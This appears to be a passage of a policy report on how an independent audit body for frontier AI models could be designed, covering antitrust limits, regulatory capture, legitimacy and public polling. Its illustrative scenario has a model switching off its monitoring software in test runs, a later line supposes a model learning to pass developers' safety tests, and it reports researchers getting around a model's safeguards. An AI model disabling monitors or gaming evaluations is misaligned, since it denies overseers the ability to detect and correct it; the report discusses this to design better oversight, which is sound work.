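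Felstead considers a government order the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. An agency could supervise the arrangement, but according to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Any other agency would probably need a new law.

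A state such as California could also try. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), private parties are exempt from federal antitrust law if a state clearly adopts their restriction on competition as its own policy and actively supervises it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a state board controlled by dentists also needed this supervision. State officials would therefore have to review the substance of each slowdown, especially if developers held many of the audit body's seats. The president or Congress could still try to override the state.

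Federal help looks unlikely soon. Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier this year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had enacted none by the time of the lawsuit. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed their request as "moat-digging", a way to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

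These critics have a point, because a slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead. That is a reason to give the decision to a public authority. Until the law changes, an audit body should report a danger to each developer separately, let each decide alone, and never share one developer's plans with another.

### One finding, ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on March 20. On March 10, auditors report that the model switched off the software monitoring it in 6 of 400 test runs. The test may be faulty. A retest would settle whether it is by March 30, so waiting for it would delay the release by ten days.

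The figures in this example are invented. The auditors put the chance of a real danger at 20%. Delaying release for a ten-day retest costs the developer $20 million a day, or $200 million in total. If the danger is real and the model has already been released, it causes $5 billion of harm before the retest ends. The developer would pay $500 million of that, and other people would bear the rest.

For society, releasing the model on time has an expected cost of $1 billion (20% of $5 billion), while waiting costs $200 million, so waiting is clearly better. It would be better at any chance of danger above 4%. The developer expects to pay only $100 million if it releases on time, and would wait only if the chance were above 40%. Its managers could therefore accept all of the audit's findings and still reasonably conclude that release was better for the company.

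| | Advisory | Certifying | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | The audit body decides on the certificate, the developer on release | A government agency |
| By when | March 20 | March 15 for the certificate | March 12 for a temporary hold |
| Appeal | None needed; the developer publishes its reply | To a panel not involved in the audit, by March 19 | To a tribunal, by March 19, then a court |
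| Cost of a false alarm | Little, if the developer goes ahead | Up to $200 million | $200 million for a ten-day delay |
| Cost of a missed danger | $5 billion | $5 billion, if the developer releases without a certificate or the body clears the model wrongly | $5 billion, if the agency or tribunal clears the model wrongly |

OpenAI's blueprint is an advisory design, so the developer would probably release the model on March 20 and publish the finding with an explanation. Bad publicity might change the developer's mind, but only if it expected the publicity to cost more than another $100 million.

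The certifying design resembles Hassabis's proposed Standards Body once review is compulsory, except that the developer may still release a model that fails. Under the 30-day review he proposes, this finding would arrive on day 20, leaving little time for an appeal. Without a certificate, the developer would lose the customers who require one until the retest was complete. Waiting would cost the developer less than releasing only if those customers made up more than half of its sales, so a new certificate that few buyers ask for would not stop this release.

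Licensing, which Anthropic's framework resembles, is the only one of the three that prevents the release regardless of what the developer wants. It is also the easiest to misuse. If the agency's slowness delayed the release by 60 days, the delay would cost the developer $1.2 billion, more than the expected harm. A politically motivated hold would cost just as much without protecting anyone.

An appeal has to be quick, but the hold should stay in force until the tribunal rules. Because the tribunal can't settle the scientific questions in a week, it should ask whether the auditors had reasonable grounds for concern and whether a narrower measure, such as releasing the model to a few monitored customers, would be enough. A licence shouldn't end the developer's responsibility. Anthropic (2026) proposes that compliance with a federal regime should not by itself protect a company from liability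 under state law.

Most findings don't justify a government veto. For a short list of catastrophic dangers, Congress could let an agency impose a 21-day hold that lapses unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. In this example, a hold imposed on March 12 would last until April 2, three days after the retest ends.

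## How such a body could be captured, and how to tell

A developer can ignore an auditor's warning and accept the criticism, but it would be better off with an auditor who never gives the warning. It could get one without bribing anybody. A president could also influence the body to protect or punish a particular company.

### Where the theory comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only a government can force people to obey, and Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would use this to keep out new rivals. The US board that licensed airlines, for example, had not allowed a new major carrier since 1938.

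Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Stigler expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. The data for four-wheeled trucks fitted all three predictions. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

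The public tends to lose contests over regulation because each person has little at stake, while a company may have billions. Frontier AI closely matches the conditions under which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely: technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

In Stigler's account, industries wanted regulation. Companies now probably put more effort into weakening it than seeking it, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy and found that they mostly feared this kind of capture, along with rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 thought the industry gained influence by setting the agenda, and ten mentioned its influence over academics.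 The study collected opinions about how influence works and did not measure it.

### What counts as proof

Accusations of capture are easy to make, since every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people make them far too freely. They would require an accuser to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong.
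2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Some famous cases of supposed capture fail this test. Historians often blamed established broadcasters for the 1927 US decision not to open more of the radio spectrum. Moss and a colleague found essentially no evidence for this, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

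The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. It is appropriate for publicly accusing an audit body of capture, but an observer needs much less evidence to decide to look more closely at one.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. Capture of an audit body is strong when the loss it causes exceeds the net benefit the body would provide if uncaptured. Suppose an uncaptured body would prevent $300 million of harm a year and cost $100 million, including developers' time, for a net benefit of $200 million. Capture that causes a yearly loss of $50 million would leave a body worth reforming, but a loss of $250 million would leave one worth abolishing or replacing.

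An auditor could reach that point more easily than most regulators, because other people rely on its verdicts. If customers and insurers stop doing their own checks after a lenient auditor passes a model, *C* could be larger than *B*.

### Depending on developers for facts and tests

Even an honest auditor may see only what the company wants it to see. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner on "information capture", in which an industry can overwhelm American agencies with complicated material because they must consider everything submitted to them. A developer could do the same to an audit team. Anthropic's second search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and no outside team could read more than a tiny sample.

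The body would similarly depend on developers for its tests. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help write the early tests, and would naturally suggest ones for abilities they already know how to measure. METR had to use Anthropic's own version of a public index when it measured how fast the company's models were improving.

Some of this is unavoidable. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty showing that regulators in a very complex field may make decisions that favour the industry, even when they are trying to serve the public, because they need the industry's knowledge. The public may still be better off than with a ban or no regulation.

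Dividing oversight among several bodies is a popular defence against capture, because a company then has to win over all of them. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that this can make collusion more expensive. But if the trouble is regulators' ignorance, as in McCarty's argument, dividing a small number of experts among several bodies makes each body more dependent on the industry. Splitting audit from enforcement avoids most of this problem, provided that nearly all the technical staff work for the auditor.

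An audit body can depend less on the developers it audits by building its own tests and choosing its own samples. Moss and Carpenter report that three American public-health agencies gained some independence from the industries they regulate partly by developing their own scientific expertise. The body also needs a right to information. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that companies may stop sharing information voluntarily if doing so can trigger enforcement.

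### Standards that suit the companies already there

A strict standard can still favour established companies. An audit the size of Apollo's project at OpenAI would cost roughly $0.9 million, which is 4.5% of a start-up's $20 million budget but less than 0.01% of a $10 billion budget. Exempting companies below the frontier removes most of this burden, but a newcomer would face the cost just as it became a serious competitor.

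Companies that help write a standard also learn about it first. On August 4 the White House showed its framework for reviewing frontier models to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials gave the details only to attendees, according to the Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). They did not invite most smaller and open-source developers.

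*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, warning that secrecy could entrench the largest developers and lead to regulatory capture. The organisations accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable for the tests themselves, but it doesn't justify hiding who must undergo review or how they can appeal. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

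Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review exempts open models. This complicates the argument about incumbents, because many of the developers left out of the meeting don't have to undergo the review. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which did attend, had campaigned against early restrictions on open models. The exemption could be a result of capture, but officials could also have had other reasons for it, such as wanting American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser would need evidence that the campaign changed the decision.

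Groups other than AI companies might also want to steer the body. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could press a central regulator to protect them from competition. Limiting the body's remit to severe safety risks would make it harder for them to use it this way.

### A shared outlook

Overseers may favour an industry because they have come to share the outlook of the people who work in it. Kwak calls this cultural capture and, in ProMarket's summary, describes three ways it can happen. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people they regard as part of their own group, by people of higher status, and by people they know socially. All three apply to AI auditors, many of whom trained with developers' staff, admire their work and socialise with them.

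Before the 2008 financial crisis, American bank regulators repeatedly took the banks' side. In 2003 one agency proposed to shield national banks from more state laws and received over 2,700 comments. Most of the individually written ones opposed the plan, but the agency kept its central part. Kwak doesn't think this proves capture, because the regulators had a plausible argument that fewer rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak's *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) concedes that cultural capture is very hard to identify in data.

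Auditors and developers could share a bias that makes both stricter about some risks but leads them to neglect others. Many people in AI safety worry most about catastrophes, and so do several developers' founders. A body that recruits heavily from the AI safety field might examine the risk of biological weapons thoroughly and barely look at fraud or addiction. Nobody would have lobbied for that, so it wouldn't be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but the public would still get less protection than it was promised.

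Rotating staff reduces the influence of friendships, but not of beliefs that a whole profession holds. Kwak suggests bringing in people from different backgrounds and appointing a "devil's advocate" inside the agency. An audit body could assign one experienced auditor to argue against each draft verdict, and publish that argument beside the final verdict. The role should rotate often, or colleagues will learn to discount whoever holds it.

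### Capture by a government

In June, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to cut off foreign nationals' access. According to the Atlantic Council, it lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated privately and officials never published the criteria, so no outsider could tell whether the department was responding to a danger or using it as leverage.

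Other companies noticed, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed that without clear rules, companies have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". In August a federal judge in California found that the law did not allow "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic’s critique" of the administration's views (Fortune, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing some national-security tasks, according to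 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judges with access to the evidence saw punishment in one case and a legitimate security concern in the other, so a reader of the news has little chance of telling the two apart.

Think tanks on both sides of American politics have warned that an administration could abuse the power to vet AI models, though these warnings do not describe actual cases. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that also signed the September letter, imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center for Technology and Innovation at the James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, argues that an administration that vets models before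 release can extract concessions from developers, including limits on what a model may say.

Written reasons make favouritism easier to detect. The Atlantic Council would require the government to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence. An audit body should also record every contact from a politician or official about a particular developer and publish the list each quarter.

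### Three overseers that failed

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. In the mid-1960s its experts estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission's reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act".

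The commission clearly put promotion ahead of openness, but Congress had given it both jobs, so it is harder to show that the industry caused this. Moss and Carpenter cite a similar finding about the agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf oil spill, where voters and legislators had also pushed for conflicting aims. An AI body that had to promote national competitiveness could fail in the same way without any developer lobbying it.

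Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

The commission found that since 2006 the regulator and TEPCO had known that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulator had not made the company act. TEPCO had opposed new safety rules through the utilities' trade association, partly because they could weaken its position in lawsuits. A second oversight body had told utilities they did not need to plan for a long power loss, then asked them to write the justification. This case nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's full standard, because investigators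 found a clear danger, a policy that favoured the industry and a deliberate campaign behind that policy. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with one outside the ministry.

American law lets aircraft makers' employees carry out some safety checks for the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The plane crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

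Investigators for a House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found two cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including a dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

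The overruled specialists are stronger evidence of capture than Boeing's concealment, which isn't evidence by itself because an agency that a company deceives may still want to protect the public. The main lesson for AI is that anyone who signs off a safety check should depend on the audit body for pay and promotion, even if a developer's engineers helped run the test.

### Would seats for civil society help?

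In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed bringing a public-interest group into the relationship between regulator and company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and have the same power to sue. A company that had won over the regulator would have to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that the company might succeed, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role.

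Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning over the auditors and a 30% chance of winning over the group watching them. If those chances are independent, the developer has only a 9% chance of winning over both. But if both groups depend on the same donor or share the same outlook, the chance may be close to 30%, and the second group adds little protection.

Some evidence suggests that such groups can be effective. Moss and Carpenter cite Gunnar Trumbull's case studies, in which consumer groups organised better than Stigler's theory predicts and gained influence because people saw them as legitimate. They also cite Daniel Schwarcz's finding that consumer representatives did best when they had expertise and a clear, shared purpose.

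But industry can usually afford more lawyers and researchers. Jason and Susan Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American federal rules and found that only businesses' comments influenced the final rules. Participation can also be faked. After the Fukushima accident, the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that Japan's nuclear regulator had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting in 2007.

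Civil-society seats are worth having mainly if they come with the other rights that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left the Global Network Initiative because it couldn't get the information it needed as a member. An audit body should give its civil-society members access to unredacted evidence, under a duty of secrecy, and pay for technical advisers they choose. It would also need to check these members for industry ties, so that the seats don't gradually go to people close to the developers.

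### Signs an observer could track

Outsiders can track auditors' output but not their thinking. The body should start publishing figures on that output in its first year, because later changes will be hard to interpret without a baseline.

| Sign | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer adverse findings per audit | Auditors have become lenient | Developers have improved, or the body has chosen easier subjects |
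| Findings that soften after a company comments | The company is negotiating the verdict | The company corrected real mistakes |
| Few tests designed without developers | The body can't question what developers choose to measure | Developers have the best tests |
| Staff who leave for companies they audited | Hope of a job influenced their work | There are few other employers |
| Managers who overrule auditors, mostly in a developer's favour | Pressure reaches the body through its managers | The auditors were too quick to find fault |
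| Different treatment of similar faults | Favouritism, perhaps political | The cases differed in ways outsiders can't see |

The first sign is unreliable when the body completes few audits. Suppose 40% of audits normally produce an adverse finding and the body completes 12 a year. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of two or fewer adverse findings in a year is about 8%. Over three years, the chance of seven or fewer in 36 audits is below 1%, so a fall that lasts that long needs an explanation. Auditors could also keep the number up by reporting trivial faults, so observers should count serious findings separately. Having a second team repeat some audits would help show whether developers had really improved.

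Changes to an audit after the company comments on it will nearly always favour the company, even if the body is honest, because companies rarely complain about mistakes that flatter them. An observer should separate corrections of fact, which need supporting evidence, from changes to the auditors' judgement. If the facts stay the same but a rating changes from "inadequate" to "developing", the auditors should have to explain why.

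The gap between a model's results on the developer's tests and on the body's own tests is more informative than the share of tests that outsiders wrote. If a model passes 95% of the developer's tests of a safeguard but only 70% of the body's, the developer's tests may be too easy, or the model may have learned to pass them. The body's tests could also be faulty, so someone should check a sample of the failures by hand.

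Comparing how strictly auditors treated a future employer with how strictly they treated other developers is more useful than just recording where they go to work next, which shows little by itself. Tabakovic and Wollmann made this kind of comparison for patent examiners. But an AI body might have only a dozen departures a year, so the comparison could take many years to show anything and would probably reveal only gross favouritism.

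None of these figures would prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of what the developer or politician intended and did. That evidence would be in draft reports, meeting records and messages, which the body should keep for at least ten years. Whenever several of the figures worsen together, the body should let an outside reviewer read these records. Neither the developers nor the president should appoint the reviewer.

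## Whether the public and other countries would accept its judgement

Even an independent audit body can fail if people ignore its verdicts. It might clear a model that many people fear, or hold back one that a foreign government wants to use. Those who dislike the decision need a reason to accept it anyway.

### Authority, procedure and results

The public and other countries could have three reasons to accept the body's judgement. The first is that an elected legislature, or someone else with the right to do so, gave the body its authority. The second is that the body heard both sides, published its reasoning and treated every developer alike. The third is that its earlier judgements turned out well. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

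An overseer can have clear authority and still struggle to do its work. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to watch over counter-terrorism programmes, but vacancies have often stopped it from operating, according to Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and it had published just eight reports on counter-terrorism programmes since its creation.

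The US government's secretive review of frontier models also has official authority, but according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, even the administration didn't seem to know what a developer had to do to get approval. By contrast, neither voters nor a legislature chose INPO, and it keeps its reports secret, yet people who know the industry respect it because the plants run well.

A new AI body would have no track record, and earning one could take a long time. If the chance of a serious AI accident were 5% a year, five years would pass without one 77% of the time, even if the audits did nothing to reduce the risk. In its early years, the body would have to rely on its authority and procedures to be trusted.

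### Meta's Oversight Board

The best test of a company-funded independent overseer is Meta's Oversight Board, which launched in 2019 and began work in 2020. Users of Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to it when they think Meta was wrong to remove a post or leave one up.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust so that it can't stop a member's pay over an unwelcome ruling. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. In July, the Board had 20 members, whom it described as experts from varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds (Oversight Board, 2026). Under its charter, members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a ruling. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them.

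Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations about its rules. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are both Board members, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that by July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 rulings and 300 recommendations. That is fewer than 50 rulings a year from millions of requests, and each ruling can take months, as *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* points out.

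The percentage of the Oversight Board's recommendations that Meta has adopted does not show how often the Board changed Meta's mind. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74% of 317 recommendations, or about 235, but includes those still in progress and those that Meta says describe work it already does. The total also contains repeats, since an appendix published by Meta groups similar recommendations from three separate cases.

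Meta has made some real changes following the Oversight Board's guidance. For example, it gave users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government complaint. The rate of such notices rose over one year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

The Board's advice on AI-generated content has been useful but limited in its effect. Its 2024 report listed Meta's labelling of such content among the changes the Board had brought about. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). Meta's funding evidently hasn't stopped the Board from criticising the company, but years of recommendations hadn't fixed the problem either. The Board itself admitted to frustrations after its first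 five years (Dawn, *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*).

Several Oversight Board members now offer the Board's experience to AI companies. Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) drew on it to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The Board then addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

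Yoshino and Lemos's minimum conditions include irrevocable funding, staggered terms, global membership, published reasons and a requirement that the company respond publicly to both rulings and recommendations. By these standards, they find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust too secretive. Its governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve only one year, and shareholders can override it, although directors it appointed now hold a majority on the company's board. They also cite Nossel's criticism that the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude has no means of enforcement and does not recognise users' rights.

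These Oversight Board members have a stake in the answer, because work for a second company would bring the Board credibility and perhaps new money. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta seems to be re-evaluating its relationship with the Board and has always controlled how much influence the Board has.

Meta gave up fairly little by binding itself to the Board's rulings. Restoring one post costs it almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The Board can also read the post it is judging, whereas an AI auditor needs evidence that only the developer holds. The Board's record is a good argument for a funding trust and published reasons, but weak evidence that a developer would voluntarily accept binding rulings on its most valuable product.

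### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

A large majority of Americans want outside checks on AI companies. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

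People agree much less about who should do the checking, and their answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Independent experts came first in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Fox News poll found voters split, with the tech industry slightly ahead. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked who should run advanced AI systems, which is a slightly different question from who should audit them.

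| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Americans | Which three they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of them 17% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Whether to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
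| Verasight, published July 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Whom they trust more to determine whether a model is safe | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Fox News | US voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 US adults | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (one choice) | "None of the above" came first; most of those who chose an institution picked a multinational or public-private partnership |

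Sargent and colleagues count people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of them may have distrusted every choice. Either way, many Americans haven't made up their minds, and a new body's first success or scandal could strongly influence them.

A purely governmental body would have trouble keeping the trust of both parties. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Yet CBS News found in May that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Trust in a federal auditor could therefore depend on which party controls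 the White House.

Independent experts also did well in Fathom's *AI Governance*, where 71% of respondents trusted them, compared with 61% for tech companies and 51% for federal agencies. Fathom promotes private verifiers, so it has an interest in that result, but Navigator Research's poll supports it. However, Navigator asked about experts "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry" without naming them or saying who employed or funded them. Auditors paid from developers' fees may be less popular. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public.

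### "Nobody elected it"

Experts who could delay a major product would have considerable power over people who never voted for them. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, uses the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough without democratic oversight.

The best reply is that voters don't elect air-crash investigators or federal judges either, but they do elect the people who create those posts and can change the rules. This reply works only if a legislature has authorised the audit body, which is a strong reason to found it by statute even if it remains a private non-profit. The designer also has to consider the constitutional limits on a private body's powers and the risk of neglect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a founding law but too few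 staff and members, so the statute should also guarantee a budget and a way to fill empty seats.

A statute can't settle every question of values in advance. Auditors may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but they can't determine from their expertise how much of that risk is worth taking to get new medicines sooner.

A citizens' panel could advise on whether the public would accept the body's judgement. Organisers choose the members by lot, and the members hear evidence over several weekends before making recommendations. The panel has to be fairly large to include minority views. If 10% of the public holds a view, a random panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it, while a panel of 100 will almost certainly include someone who does. People who accept the invitation may be unusually interested in AI, so the organisers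 should also match the panel to the population by age, education and use of AI.

Whoever picks the witnesses can steer such a panel, so developers and their critics should each choose some. The panel should advise on general thresholds and leave the auditors to judge individual models, because it couldn't understand the confidential evidence in time. The body's board should have to respond to the panel's recommendations in writing, as Meta does with the Oversight Board's.

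### Whom civil society speaks for

The public does not choose the civil society groups that fill the seats meant to represent it. Charities answer to their donors and campaign groups to their members, who may care much more about AI than most people do.

Some advocates want to give these groups an even larger role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should build an alternative to the rules AI companies now write for everyone else, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. It also questions the independence of universities, which the industry increasingly funds. This is a good argument for independence from the companies, but an independent founder may still lack a public mandate.

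The stronger case for including civil-society members is that they can be useful without representing the public, as long as their interests differ from the developers' and they can see the evidence. Leaving them out also looks bad. The Center for AI Policy's *Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (2024) attacked a Homeland Security advisory board on AI that included ten AI companies, and complained that nobody outside the industry could veto an unsafe release.

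Open nominations would help. Anyone could propose a candidate, and the body would publish each candidate's funders and the reasons for its choice. Established groups would still have an advantage, because they know how to apply and can spare staff to do it. The body could reserve one or two public seats for people who have served on a citizens' panel and have no organisation supporting them.

### Risks the audits leave out

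The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that people would distrust a body that tested only for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and left out effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) similarly objects to relying on laboratory tests of a few models labelled "frontier". The group wants checks at every stage of development and use, because testing at one stage can't protect people's rights and safety.

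Polls suggest that the public's fears overlap with the auditors' but are broader. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% effects on society, such as fake content. Even the safety category included scams, which an audit of catastrophic risks might not cover.

There is still a good case for a narrow remit, because experts in biological weapons have no special knowledge of wages, and a body that takes on every worry may do all of its work badly. But the body must not let people mistake a narrow check for a broad one. It should say that a model passed particular tests, such as those for hacking and biological weapons, rather than call the model "safe". Each report should list the harms the auditors did not examine and name any agency that covers them.

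Auditors could also share incidental findings from their audits. For example, METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is partly evidence about AI's effect on jobs, and labour economists could use a version with the trade secrets removed.

### Lending credibility to developers

An audit can make a careless developer look responsible. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an online essay, argues that outside evaluators do harm because they end up having to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. It adds that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to hold back a model.

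That last claim looks out of date after the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But those restrictions required a government order, which supports the essay's larger point that findings need legal force.

How much credit a developer deserves for passing an audit depends on how often auditors miss faults, but developers could advertise a pass in the same words either way. Suppose 20% of models have a serious hidden fault and the auditors pass every sound model. If they also pass 70% of the faulty ones, a model that has passed still has a 15% chance of being faulty, only slightly lower than before the audit. If they pass only 10% of the faulty ones, the chance falls to about 2%.

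The body can estimate its miss rate by having one team plant faults in a test model and seeing how many another team finds. It should publish the result, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. It can also keep the burden of proof on the developer by giving a verdict of "safety not shown" when the evidence is insufficient. Without that option, auditors who find nothing wrong will be under pressure to pass the model.

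Publishing dissents would help readers judge how much to rely on a verdict. If two of seven auditors thought a safeguard was inadequate, the body should publish their reasons beside the majority's, without their names if they prefer. A developer will quote any dissent in its favour to undermine an adverse finding, but that is a smaller problem than a show of unanimity that later turns out to be false.

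### Acceptance in other countries

The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American body, funded by the industry, as the judge of international standards. Hassabis says the United States should lead because of its technical and economic standing. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only reason he gives for foreign companies to submit is access to the American market. China had already called for a global organisation open to all countries.

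Public opinion abroad is also a problem. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and gives the median share of adults who trust each power to regulate AI effectively:

| | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The European Union had a median of 48% even in countries outside it. An American body would therefore gain more acceptance by adding a European partner than by winning another endorsement in Washington. A Chinese-led body would start with even less acceptance than an American one.

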